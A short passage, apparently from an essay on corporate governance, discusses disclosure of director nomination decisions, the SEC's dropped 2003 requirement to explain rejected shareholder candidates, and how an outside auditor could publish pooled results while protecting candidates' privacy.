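Companies would probably resist the last row most. The SEC proposed requiring them to explain why they rejected certain candidates recommended by shareholders, but it dropped the requirement from the 2003 rules, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Relating to Director Nomination Process*. Publishing only counts avoids much of the difficulty because counts don't name anyone. With only 12 finalists, though, people in the industry might guess who the five challengers were, and some good candidates would decline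 to be considered. An outside auditor could hold the files and publish only the test's result, pooled across the organizations that use the same software.
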